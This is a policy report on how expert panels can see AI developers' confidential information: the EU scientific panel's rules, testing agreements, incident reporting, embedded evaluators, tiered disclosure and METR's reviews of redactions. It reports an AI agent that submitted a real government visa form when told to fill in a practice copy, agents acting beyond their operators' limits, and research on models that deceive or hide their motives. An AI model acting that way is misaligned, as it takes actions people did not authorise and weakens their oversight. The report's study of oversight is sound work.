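Article 78 requires everyone who helps apply the Act, including outside experts, to keep what they learn confidential. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, must protect it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The duty covers source code and other trade secrets, but EU law makes an exception for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest. An expert would be unwise to rely on that exception without talking to a lawyer.

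### How the EU's scientific panel gets to see documents

The scientific panel that advises the AI Office cannot demand anything from a developer directly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how its members can ask the Commission to do it for them:

1. The Commission consults the panel's chair and appoints a rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, and two contributors.
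2. The rapporteur gets permission from at least a third of the panel to make a request. On a panel of 60, that is 20 members.
3. The rapporteur has to show the AI Office that the task is impossible without the documents, and that the request asks for no more than the task needs.
4. The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request, taking the developer's trade secrets into account. If it refuses, it must give reasons. If it agrees, it prepares a decision for the Commission to send the developer a request.
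5. The rapporteur promises in writing to use the documents only for the stated purpose, and describes how the group will keep them safe. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a leak.

Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read the documents, and only for a limited time, so the 20 members who authorised the request do not see them. This keeps the risk of a leak low, but it removes one of the main benefits of a large panel, because nobody else can check how the three readers interpreted a test result.

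The restriction matters most when the panel uses its strongest power, the "qualified alert". Under Article 90 the panel can send one to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union or is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. An alert needs the votes of 31 of the panel's 60 members, a majority. If it rests on confidential documents, most of those voting will have to trust the three colleagues who read them.

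The AI Office has two weeks to act on a complete alert or close it. It must give reasons for refusing a request for documents, but the regulation does not require reasons for closing an alert. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the Commission pays only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so an expert with a full-time job may have to document a dangerous model in her spare time.

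The regulation allows "all appropriate measures" against a panel member who leaks confidential information, but names only dismissal. That seems mild compared with the developer's possible fine of hundreds of millions of euros. Under the EU treaties, a member's duty of secrecy continues after they leave the panel.

The conflict-of-interest rules in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) excluded anyone employed by or under contract to an AI provider, both when they applied and throughout the two-year term. Applicants had to declare professional ties from the previous five years, but these did not automatically exclude them. Someone who had left a developer a month earlier could apply, and the Commission would have to decide how much that mattered. This is probably sensible, since few independent people have tested a recent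 model.

### Testing agreements in the United States and the United Kingdom

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US government's AI testing institute access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements with the main developers. Government staff run the tests, and an official who leaks a company's secrets can be prosecuted. The companies face no legal penalty if they stop cooperating.

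The US institute has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days, his replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of its parent institute now runs it. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could alter or mute the findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the office more money and attention.

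The more serious problem for an outside panel that relies on a testing institute is that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in the same month the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of the most advanced models but did not release it. Outsiders therefore cannot read the results or the evaluation standard.

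In November 2024 the institute also created the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce, with officials from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, among others. The group was to test models for risks in nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. This gives military experts a role in the testing, but they are government officials who want to know what a model could do for an enemy. The group was not asked to examine how the US armed forces use AI.

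Under a voluntary testing agreement, a developer that trusts the testers may show them an unfinished model months before a law would require it to, and the testers can ask informal questions. But the developer can leave the agreement when the results become embarrassing.

### Closed sessions at the FDA

The FDA has shown trade secrets to outside experts for decades. A company that wants to sell a high-risk medical device must send the agency its test data and manufacturing details. When the FDA asks one of its panels for advice, the members can read the confidential parts of the file. The panel debates most of the application in public, takes public comments, and closes the session only while it discusses the secrets. The agency must state its legal reason for the closure.

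The company cooperates because it will not get approval otherwise. Panel members are special government employees, so the Trade Secrets Act also binds them, and a member who leaks can go to prison for up to a year.

The arrangement works without giving the panel investigative powers, because everyone involved has something to lose. However, it applies only to products that companies submit. The FDA's November 2025 meeting on AI therapists involved no trade secrets because the product was hypothetical. Companies whose general chatbots people already use for emotional support have not applied for approval, so psychiatrists on FDA panels have no right to see their safety tests.

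Any US federal advisory committee, including one on jobs, can close a session to discuss trade secrets. But a jobs committee would not have the FDA's power to refuse approval, so it would have to persuade developers to share their secrets.

### Incident reports

The US government has moved fastest on incident reports. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a series of events from October 2026. The model behind Anthropic's visa applications was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. The Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately.

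Stan reports that Emil Michael, who leads the Force's reporting committee, is designing the process to cover breaches and hacks as well as jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

The day after the Force's first meeting, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), mainly for companies that train and test advanced agents. The ninth of its ten practices is to notify the government. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should meet any legal duties to report and also share control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and a centre at the National Security Agency. They should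 tell the public early where appropriate. The list of recipients does not include an outside panel.

The agencies' definition excludes damage done by an agent that an outsider has tricked, because the agencies count the action as instructed, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A developer could therefore follow the definition and still not report an attack that Michael's process is supposed to cover. The definition probably also excludes a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions in an ordinary conversation, because the chatbot has not gone beyond its task.

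It is also unclear whether reporting is compulsory. The agencies call their practices voluntary. The Force said that notification was not optional, but its statement named no penalty for late reports, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish news report. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that nobody has explained how the government will monitor compliance. MeriTalk reported that Jay Clayton, who chairs the Force, cited the visa applications in a 17 October interview as a reason to consider mandatory reporting.

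Michael threatened to use export controls against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Otherwise the Force relies on existing laws. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports that legal experts consider this difficult, because legislators did not write product liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* quotes Michael promising on 4 November to set out within "the next week or two" which laws apply to AI developers.

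*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reported at the end of November that, for now, companies decide how, when and what to report. Anthropic, for example, went to the government on its own initiative but did not name all the affected agencies in its public report. A panel working only from that report would not know which agencies to ask.

A court can compel more disclosure. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In a US lawsuit each side can demand documents from the other, and a judge can punish a refusal. Judges often restrict the most sensitive documents to the lawyers and the experts they hire. Those experts may learn more about OpenAI's incidents than any advisory panel, but they are generally not allowed to use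 that information outside the case.

### Protection for people who report

The legal protection the Force discussed in November was for organisations, such as banks and energy companies. An engineer at an AI company who thinks her employer is hiding an incident needs a different kind of protection, against dismissal.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law or serious dangers that AI poses to the public. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026 and that it was still pending in November.

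The bill covers dangers to public health as well as to public safety and national security. If an employee knew that a chatbot was making users' delusions worse, her claim to protection under the bill would therefore be stronger than her employer's reason to report the problem under the agencies' practices. The bill would give less protection to someone with figures on job losses, because replacing staff with software is not illegal and is not usually considered a danger to public safety.

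### Outside auditors under the White House accord

The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 has four layers, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Each company promises to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess them, and have a board committee oversee the work. The controls are meant to cover areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and to stop models from entering systems without permission.

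Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, much as it does for its finances, but financial auditors work to shared standards and answer to a regulator. The AI auditors report to the company's board, and the accord gives no public panel a right to read their reports.

The Force has since added deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The Force's term ends less than two weeks after that, so unless the White House extends it, the officials who set the deadlines may no longer be in place to review the results. The deadlines are voluntary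 commitments, and a company that misses them breaks no law.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company for weeks or months and can see much of what its staff see. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

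Both companies have started. Anthropic announced its first arrangements on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Host | Arrangement | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff with access like an employee's | The risks of Anthropic's models and its safety practices |
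| SecureBio | Anthropic | Limited access | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | At an early stage | Model tests, including attempts to break safeguards |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them |
| METR | OpenAI | Two assessments | Training and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning |
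| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Models during training, to find faults |

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, it shows the evidence to outside evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. It wants evaluators who own no shares in the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says METR's staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models.

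Excluding customer data protects users' privacy, but it also denies panels on employment and mental health the usage data and conversation records they need most.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. The company says assessors get whatever their evaluation needs, which can include versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and talks with researchers. An employee-like position normally includes talking to colleagues, but Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal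 messages.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to accept them, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise, even if it may satisfy the accord.

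The critics seem right about the promise, but the evaluators can publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, which few public panels can do. Apollo Research calls this freedom essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce describes its working conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, before the assessment has produced any results. Readers can therefore consider what the evaluators could not see when judging a finding.

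Embedded evaluators have three weaknesses as a replacement for a legal right. First, the companies choose them. Second, the companies can let the arrangement lapse, and the published plans at OpenAI run for six weeks or four months. Third, there are very few evaluators. METR is inside both companies and also investigated the Hugging Face break-in. If it fell out with one developer over a critical report, it would lose much of its access, and the public would lose one of its few independent sources.

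### Which subjects' experts get access

The table shows whether experts in each of this report's five subjects have a place in these arrangements.

| Route | Employment | Mental health | Warfare | Surveillance | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Possible | Possible | No | Possible | Yes, in two of eight fields |
| US and UK testing | No | Marginal | Officials only | No | Yes |
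| FDA closed sessions | No | Yes, for medical devices | No | No | For the security of devices |
| US incident reports | No | Probably not | A defence official designs the process | No | Yes |
| Accord auditors | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Indirectly, through tests for manipulation | No | No | Partly |

Most access concerns cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The accord, the government testing and SecureBio's review all cover these weapons, but the table includes them only where they overlap with warfare, because the main concern is what criminals or terrorists might make with a model's help. The embedded evaluators mostly study whether models deceive or escape the people in charge of them. This subject is closely connected to cybersecurity, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, but has no connection to jobs.

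The EU panel comes closest to an exception. Its call for experts lists eight fields, two of them about cybersecurity. It also gives "economic impact analysis" as one example of how to evaluate a model, and includes public health and fundamental rights in a list of risks. A labour economist or a psychiatrist who had already done research on AI could therefore qualify. Even then, any request for documents would have to serve one of the panel's tasks, which are mainly about enforcing the AI Act and spotting risks across the Union.

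A psychiatrist could probably justify asking for a developer's tests of how its chatbot responds to suicidal users, because the Act's definition of a systemic risk includes serious effects on public health. An economist would have a harder time. The definition also covers effects on society as a whole, so he could argue that it includes mass unemployment, but the documents that developers must keep contain little information about who uses a model and for what. The Act does not cover military systems.

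Britain's institute shows that the concentration is partly a choice. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on serious security risks, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has also surveyed people about using chatbots for emotional support, but a survey doesn't require access to a developer's files.

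There are good reasons to start with attacks and weapons, since they could do great harm quickly and the developer often holds the only evidence before the harm occurs. Employment experts can learn a lot from public statistics without relying on a developer's goodwill. But the case for leaving mental health until later is weaker, because the most useful evidence is in the developer's conversation logs and the harm may already be happening.

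Two legal routes to confidential company information cover mental health but not employment. One is the FDA's power over medical devices. The other is the FTC's power to order companies to answer detailed questions about their business without first accusing them of anything, which it used in its 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots. FTC staff who leak a company's secrets can go to prison. But an outside panel of psychiatrists would see the answers only if the FTC brought the panel's members in as advisers.

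None of these routes gives a panel on jobs a comparable right, even though the usage totals it needs are the least sensitive kind of confidential information. Some developers already publish such figures, but they choose which ones to publish and when to stop.

The simplest remedy may be the UK's Office for National Statistics, an institution with no connection to AI. It can legally require businesses to provide data, and its staff can be imprisoned for disclosing personal information from it. Accredited researchers can study its records in a secure setting, with names and other identifying details removed. The office could in principle ask developers how British customers use their models and let a labour panel's economists analyse the answers, although it might struggle to compel a developer based abroad.

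## How panels can use secrets and still publish findings

A panel that obtains a developer's files still has to decide who can read them, where, and how much to tell the public. The EU's scientific panel, for example, lets only three of its 60 members read such files.

Grades of access are a compromise between that rule and letting every member read everything. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that progress in estimating AI risks depends partly on "transparent and tiered disclosure", in which different readers see different amounts. Four grades would probably be enough for AI panels:

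- the full result, with the test, the scores and a record of what the model did;
- a summary, which gives the main finding without the method;
- a trend, which shows only whether results have risen or fallen since earlier models;
- nothing except the title of the document.

The title matters because a panel that doesn't know about an evaluation cannot argue that it needs to see more of it.

Companies that warn each other about cyberattacks already use something similar, called the Traffic Light Protocol. Only the named recipients may see a red document. Recipients can share an amber one inside their own organisation and with clients who need it, and a green one with others in their field. Anyone may see a clear one. The sender picks the colour. In an AI panel, a developer could mark everything red, so the secretariat should be able to challenge a label.

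### Where members read, and who holds the data

The strictest way to show someone a full result is to require them to read it on the developer's premises. In US patent lawsuits, experts often examine the other side's source code on a computer with no network connection, in a supervised room, and may print only a limited number of pages. An AI panel could copy these rules almost unchanged, but members would spend a lot of time travelling, and the developer would see which files interested them.

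A trusted intermediary can instead hold the data and answer questions, so members never handle the files. An economist could ask what share of last month's requests concerned accounting and get a number. One intermediary can serve every panel, and only its own staff need vetting. But it holds several companies' secrets in one place, which makes it worth attacking. METR, a research organisation that several developers trust with confidential information, disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

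Removing names protects people better than it protects companies. A panel can delete an engineer's name from an incident log without losing much information. But only a few companies train the most capable models, so an anonymous account of agents breaking into a popular host of AI models would still point to OpenAI.

Finally, a panel can publish its conclusion and withhold the evidence. This is the quickest arrangement, but it requires the most trust from readers.

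### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model on 50 widely used programs. The model finds a serious, previously unreported flaw in 12 of them, and the makers have fixed only three so far. The developer shares the result in confidence with a parent body that has a panel for each of the five subjects.

| Panel | Access | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Full result | The kinds of flaw, the cost of finding each one and how much people helped, to judge how soon attackers could do the same |
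| Warfare | Summary | Whether armed forces use the affected programs, and how skilled the operator has to be |
| Surveillance | Short summary | Whether the flaws are in phones or messaging apps, where spyware usually gets in |
| Employment | Trend | Whether each new model needs less human help, which affects the jobs of security testers |
| Mental health | Nothing | The result has no bearing on users' health |

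Even the full result should leave out the names of the nine programs that have no fix. The programs' makers need those names urgently, but the cybersecurity panel can judge the model without them.

The warfare panel has only a summary, so it cannot tell whether the test resembled a real military network. It would have to ask the cybersecurity panel, which can answer without sharing the file. A panel of officials with security clearance might reasonably ask for the full result. The mental health panel would need to know more if one of the programs stored therapy notes, but it could learn from the program's maker which patients were at risk without reading the evaluation.

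Several summaries can together reveal a secret that no single summary reveals. Suppose the cybersecurity panel reports flaws in 12 of the 50 programs, and the warfare panel reports that armed forces use 11 of the 12. Neither number helps an attacker much. But if the attacker knows which 50 programs were examined, and knows that armed forces use all but four particular ones, the twelfth flawed program must be one of those four, which leaves four programs to search instead of 50.

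Written findings can be combined in the same way. If the employment panel writes that the improvement came with the latest model, and the surveillance panel writes that phones are unaffected, an attacker knows to try the latest model and ignore phones.

Statistical offices have this problem whenever they publish two tables from one survey, so they check each new table against the old ones. A parent body could ask one person to compare all the draft summaries and keep a list of what the panels have already released. She would have to know what helps an attacker, so she would probably come from the cybersecurity panel. She should be able to remove details but not conclusions, or her panel would end up editing the other four panels' findings.

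### How US airlines pool their safety data

US airlines had good reasons to keep their mistakes private, because a pilot who admitted an error could lose his licence and an airline that admitted to many bad landings could lose passengers. In 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry started Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, a programme in which an intermediary analyses data from many airlines together. The intermediary, MITRE, is a non-profit company that runs research centres for the government. Participating airlines now operate nearly all US commercial flights.

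Airlines contribute recordings of each aircraft's speed, height, flap settings and other flight data, along with reports that pilots and other staff file voluntarily when something goes wrong. Before sharing a recording, the airline removes whatever would identify the crew. Inside the airline, a gatekeeper, usually from the pilots' union, can still match a recording to its crew and ask them what happened. The FAA generally may not use these recordings to punish a pilot or an airline, except for crimes and deliberate acts.

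Neither the FAA nor a competitor can search an individual airline's records. A board of government and industry representatives approves each study, and MITRE's analysts run it and report combined figures. An airline can compare its rate of unstable landings with the average, but not with a named rival's.

A joint team of government and industry experts then recommends changes. One early study mapped where cockpit alarms warned crews that they were too close to the ground, and found clusters of warnings near high terrain in northern California. The FAA changed some of the altitudes that controllers use there. Another study, of crews who started take-off with the flaps wrongly set, led to advice on checklists.

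Pooled data can also go unused. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reviewed the pooled records and found that at least once a month between 2011 and 2024, a helicopter near the airport had come close enough to an airliner to trigger an automatic instruction to the airliner's crew to climb or descend. The intermediary had kept the secrets well, but nobody with power over the helicopter routes had acted on the pattern. An AI panel that pools incident logs therefore needs a named official who must respond to its findings.

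Pooled totals would also hide less about individual AI developers than about airlines. If two companies pool their incidents and the total is 500, each can subtract its own number and learn the other's exactly. With 40 airlines, each can learn only the combined figure for the other 39. A pool of five or six AI developers would give each one little protection, especially if one of them accounts for most of the incidents. An AI intermediary would do better to publish rates in broad bands, or to include the many companies that use the models as well as the few that train them.

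The FAA's promise not to punish airlines over their recordings would not transfer easily to AI either. The public gives up little when the FAA ignores the recordings, because the agency can still withdraw an airline's licence on other evidence. AI developers have no licence, so a promise to ignore their incident reports might leave regulators with nothing else to act on.

### Cyber information and the laws that protect it

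Owners of power stations, banks and water systems in the United States share warnings under two main laws. One, passed in 2002, covers what companies voluntarily tell the government about weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Once officials accept the information as protected, the public cannot obtain it through freedom-of-information requests, regulators cannot use it against the company, opponents cannot use it in civil lawsuits, and officials who leak it can go to prison.

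The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers day-to-day warnings, such as the address of a server that is attacking a bank. It protects companies from being sued for sharing these warnings and lets competitors exchange them without breaching competition law. Companies must first remove personal information that has nothing to do with the threat. Many share through information sharing and analysis centres, membership bodies that each serve one industry, such as the one banks set up in 1999.

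Several parts of this system stopped working in 2025:

| Date | What happened | What it had provided |
|---|---|---|
| January | The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board | Reviews of major attacks, including one on US telecoms companies that was still under way |
| March | The department closed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council | Private meetings between officials and industry, exempt from the 1972 Act on open advisory committees |
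| 30 September | Federal funding ended for the sharing centre that serves state and local governments | Free warnings and help, which the centre now charges for |
| 30 September | The 2015 Act expired | Protection from lawsuits for sharing |

Companies could still share warnings after the Act expired, and it still protected what they had shared before. But each company's lawyers had to decide whether sharing a new warning with a competitor was worth the legal risk. Congress revived the Act in November 2025, at first until 30 January 2026, and later extended it to 30 September 2026. Protection for anything shared after that date depends on a further renewal, and a founder would need to confirm that renewal before relying on it. In early 2026 the department was still preparing a replacement for the council it had closed.

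The 2002 law has no expiry date and stayed in force throughout. Industry centres funded by members' fees also kept running. If an AI panel promises developers confidentiality, the legal protection behind that promise should therefore have no end date, or at least include a clause, like the one in the 2015 Act, that continues to protect secrets shared before the law lapses. Otherwise, a developer could share a flaw in good faith and lose that protection when the law lapsed.

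### An outside reader for the redacted parts

AI developers have begun to let outside reviewers read the full version of documents that the public sees only in part. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic removed some technical passages from the public version and published two reviews with it, one by its own staff and one by METR.

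For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the redacted and unredacted versions of the report and judged the redactions on four criteria: what kind of information Anthropic had removed and how much, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the public lost more than the company gained, and whether anything removed affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions reasonable. Only two were material to its assessment: an estimate of how much more computing had gone into the model than into an earlier one, and information about the differences between two versions of the model. METR asked Anthropic to summarise both in public, and Anthropic added some description.

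METR also tested whether the company was telling it the truth. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. It then arranged to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but interviewed only one, whose account matched. The questions were more useful than the interview because they led to a correction that no reader of the public version could have prompted. Anthropic had first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out its real motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report.

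METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns a later model, covers five redacted passages. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property, but METR judged that one of the four contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. METR also thought some information in one passage could safely have been made public. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

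The review had considerable limits. Anthropic could veto publication, and METR reworded one point to reveal less about how the model had been trained. METR also did not examine whether the company should have published facts that it had shared only in private messages. A reviewer who checks a document's redactions may not address what the company never included. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that the company's August 2026 report did not include cyber risks among the main threats it considers. A cybersecurity panel could learn little about its subject from such a report, even if a reviewer approved every redaction.

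METR's later reviews vary a good deal. In May, METR (2026) agreed that one model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to show this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the company's internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their text and did neither. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has a one-sentence statement at the top that no further redacted information was important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

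### The redactions that did matter

The hardest case came in November 2026. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving around twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to AI itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. The researchers could still state their main conclusions about risk freely, and they included a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

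| METR's review | What Anthropic could do to it | Redacted evidence | Did it matter to the conclusions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Check it before publication | Details of training and model differences | Two items did |
| March 2026 | Redact or veto | Five passages | Very little |
| November 2026, on the pace of research | Redact non-public information | Most of the best evidence | Yes |

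METR's rights improved over the year, while the public saw less of the evidence. The two are consistent because the November assessment went much deeper into the company's methods than the earlier reviews had, and a reviewer with more access sees more that the developer wants to protect.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the danger that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

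His reason is serious, but a company can use it to withhold almost any inconvenient fact about its research. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it another reason to control what investors and competitors learned.

A companion review shows what an outside reader can still add. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a business consultant's commentary, reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a statement that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought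 those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The public wording was not false, but it made the threshold seem further away than the private estimate would have.

### Whether to trust a finding nobody can check

Critics can fairly object that a conclusion published without its evidence is only an opinion from someone with a good reputation. METR largely accepted this about its November assessment. According to a German translation of its summary, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. METR's own team disagreed about parts of the evidence, and outsiders cannot tell whether the members who doubted the result had the better argument.

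METR is funded by donations and takes no pay from developers, though Scripps News reports that it accepts access to their models. That access is a greater risk than money, because a reviewer who depends on a company for it may soften a finding without noticing.

The most direct solution is to appoint a second reviewer from another organisation, who reads the same files and reaches a separate conclusion. The panel then publishes both conclusions. If they disagreed, readers would know that the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic's internal reviewers did part of this in 2025, but they were employees. Independent evaluators are scarce, but a panel could train its own second reviewers by sending a member to sit with METR for one assessment and lead the next.

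Delaying publication helps when the reason for secrecy is temporary. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. For the 50 programs, the panel could publish its conclusion at once, the kinds of flaw when the makers have repaired them, and the test itself when newer models have made it obsolete. Training methods stay valuable for longer, perhaps a year or two. Evidence published that late could not affect the decision about that model, but it would show whether the reviewer had judged the evidence well, which would help readers decide how far to trust the next sealed finding. The panel has to set the publication date at the time it withholds the evidence, because the developer is unlikely to find any later moment convenient.

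The least burdensome option is to record what was withheld and why. US courts have required something similar since 1973. When a government agency refuses to release documents under freedom-of-information law, it has to list what it is withholding and justify each refusal, and a judge can read the documents in private if the reasons seem weak. METR's table in November serves a similar purpose, and its four criteria would work well as the headings of a standard form. But METR's table has no judge to enforce it. If Anthropic gives a weak reason, METR can say so publicly but cannot overrule it.

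After OpenAI had some details removed from a METR report, including longer extracts of a model's reasoning, METR's Lucas Sato wrote that the redactions had not affected the conclusions or the tone. He thought it reasonable for the company to check a text that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". A government panel's findings are meant to serve as formal oversight, so the panel needs stronger terms than METR has had. The developer should be able to request redactions, the parent body should decide whether to make them, and someone outside both should settle disputes.

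Until panels have such terms, officials can base the strength of their response on how well others have checked the finding. One reviewer's sealed finding is enough to justify more tests or a few weeks' delay to a release, because these do little harm if the reviewer is wrong. Banning a model on the same basis would be much harder to defend, particularly if the evidence came from a competitor and so could not be shown to the company.
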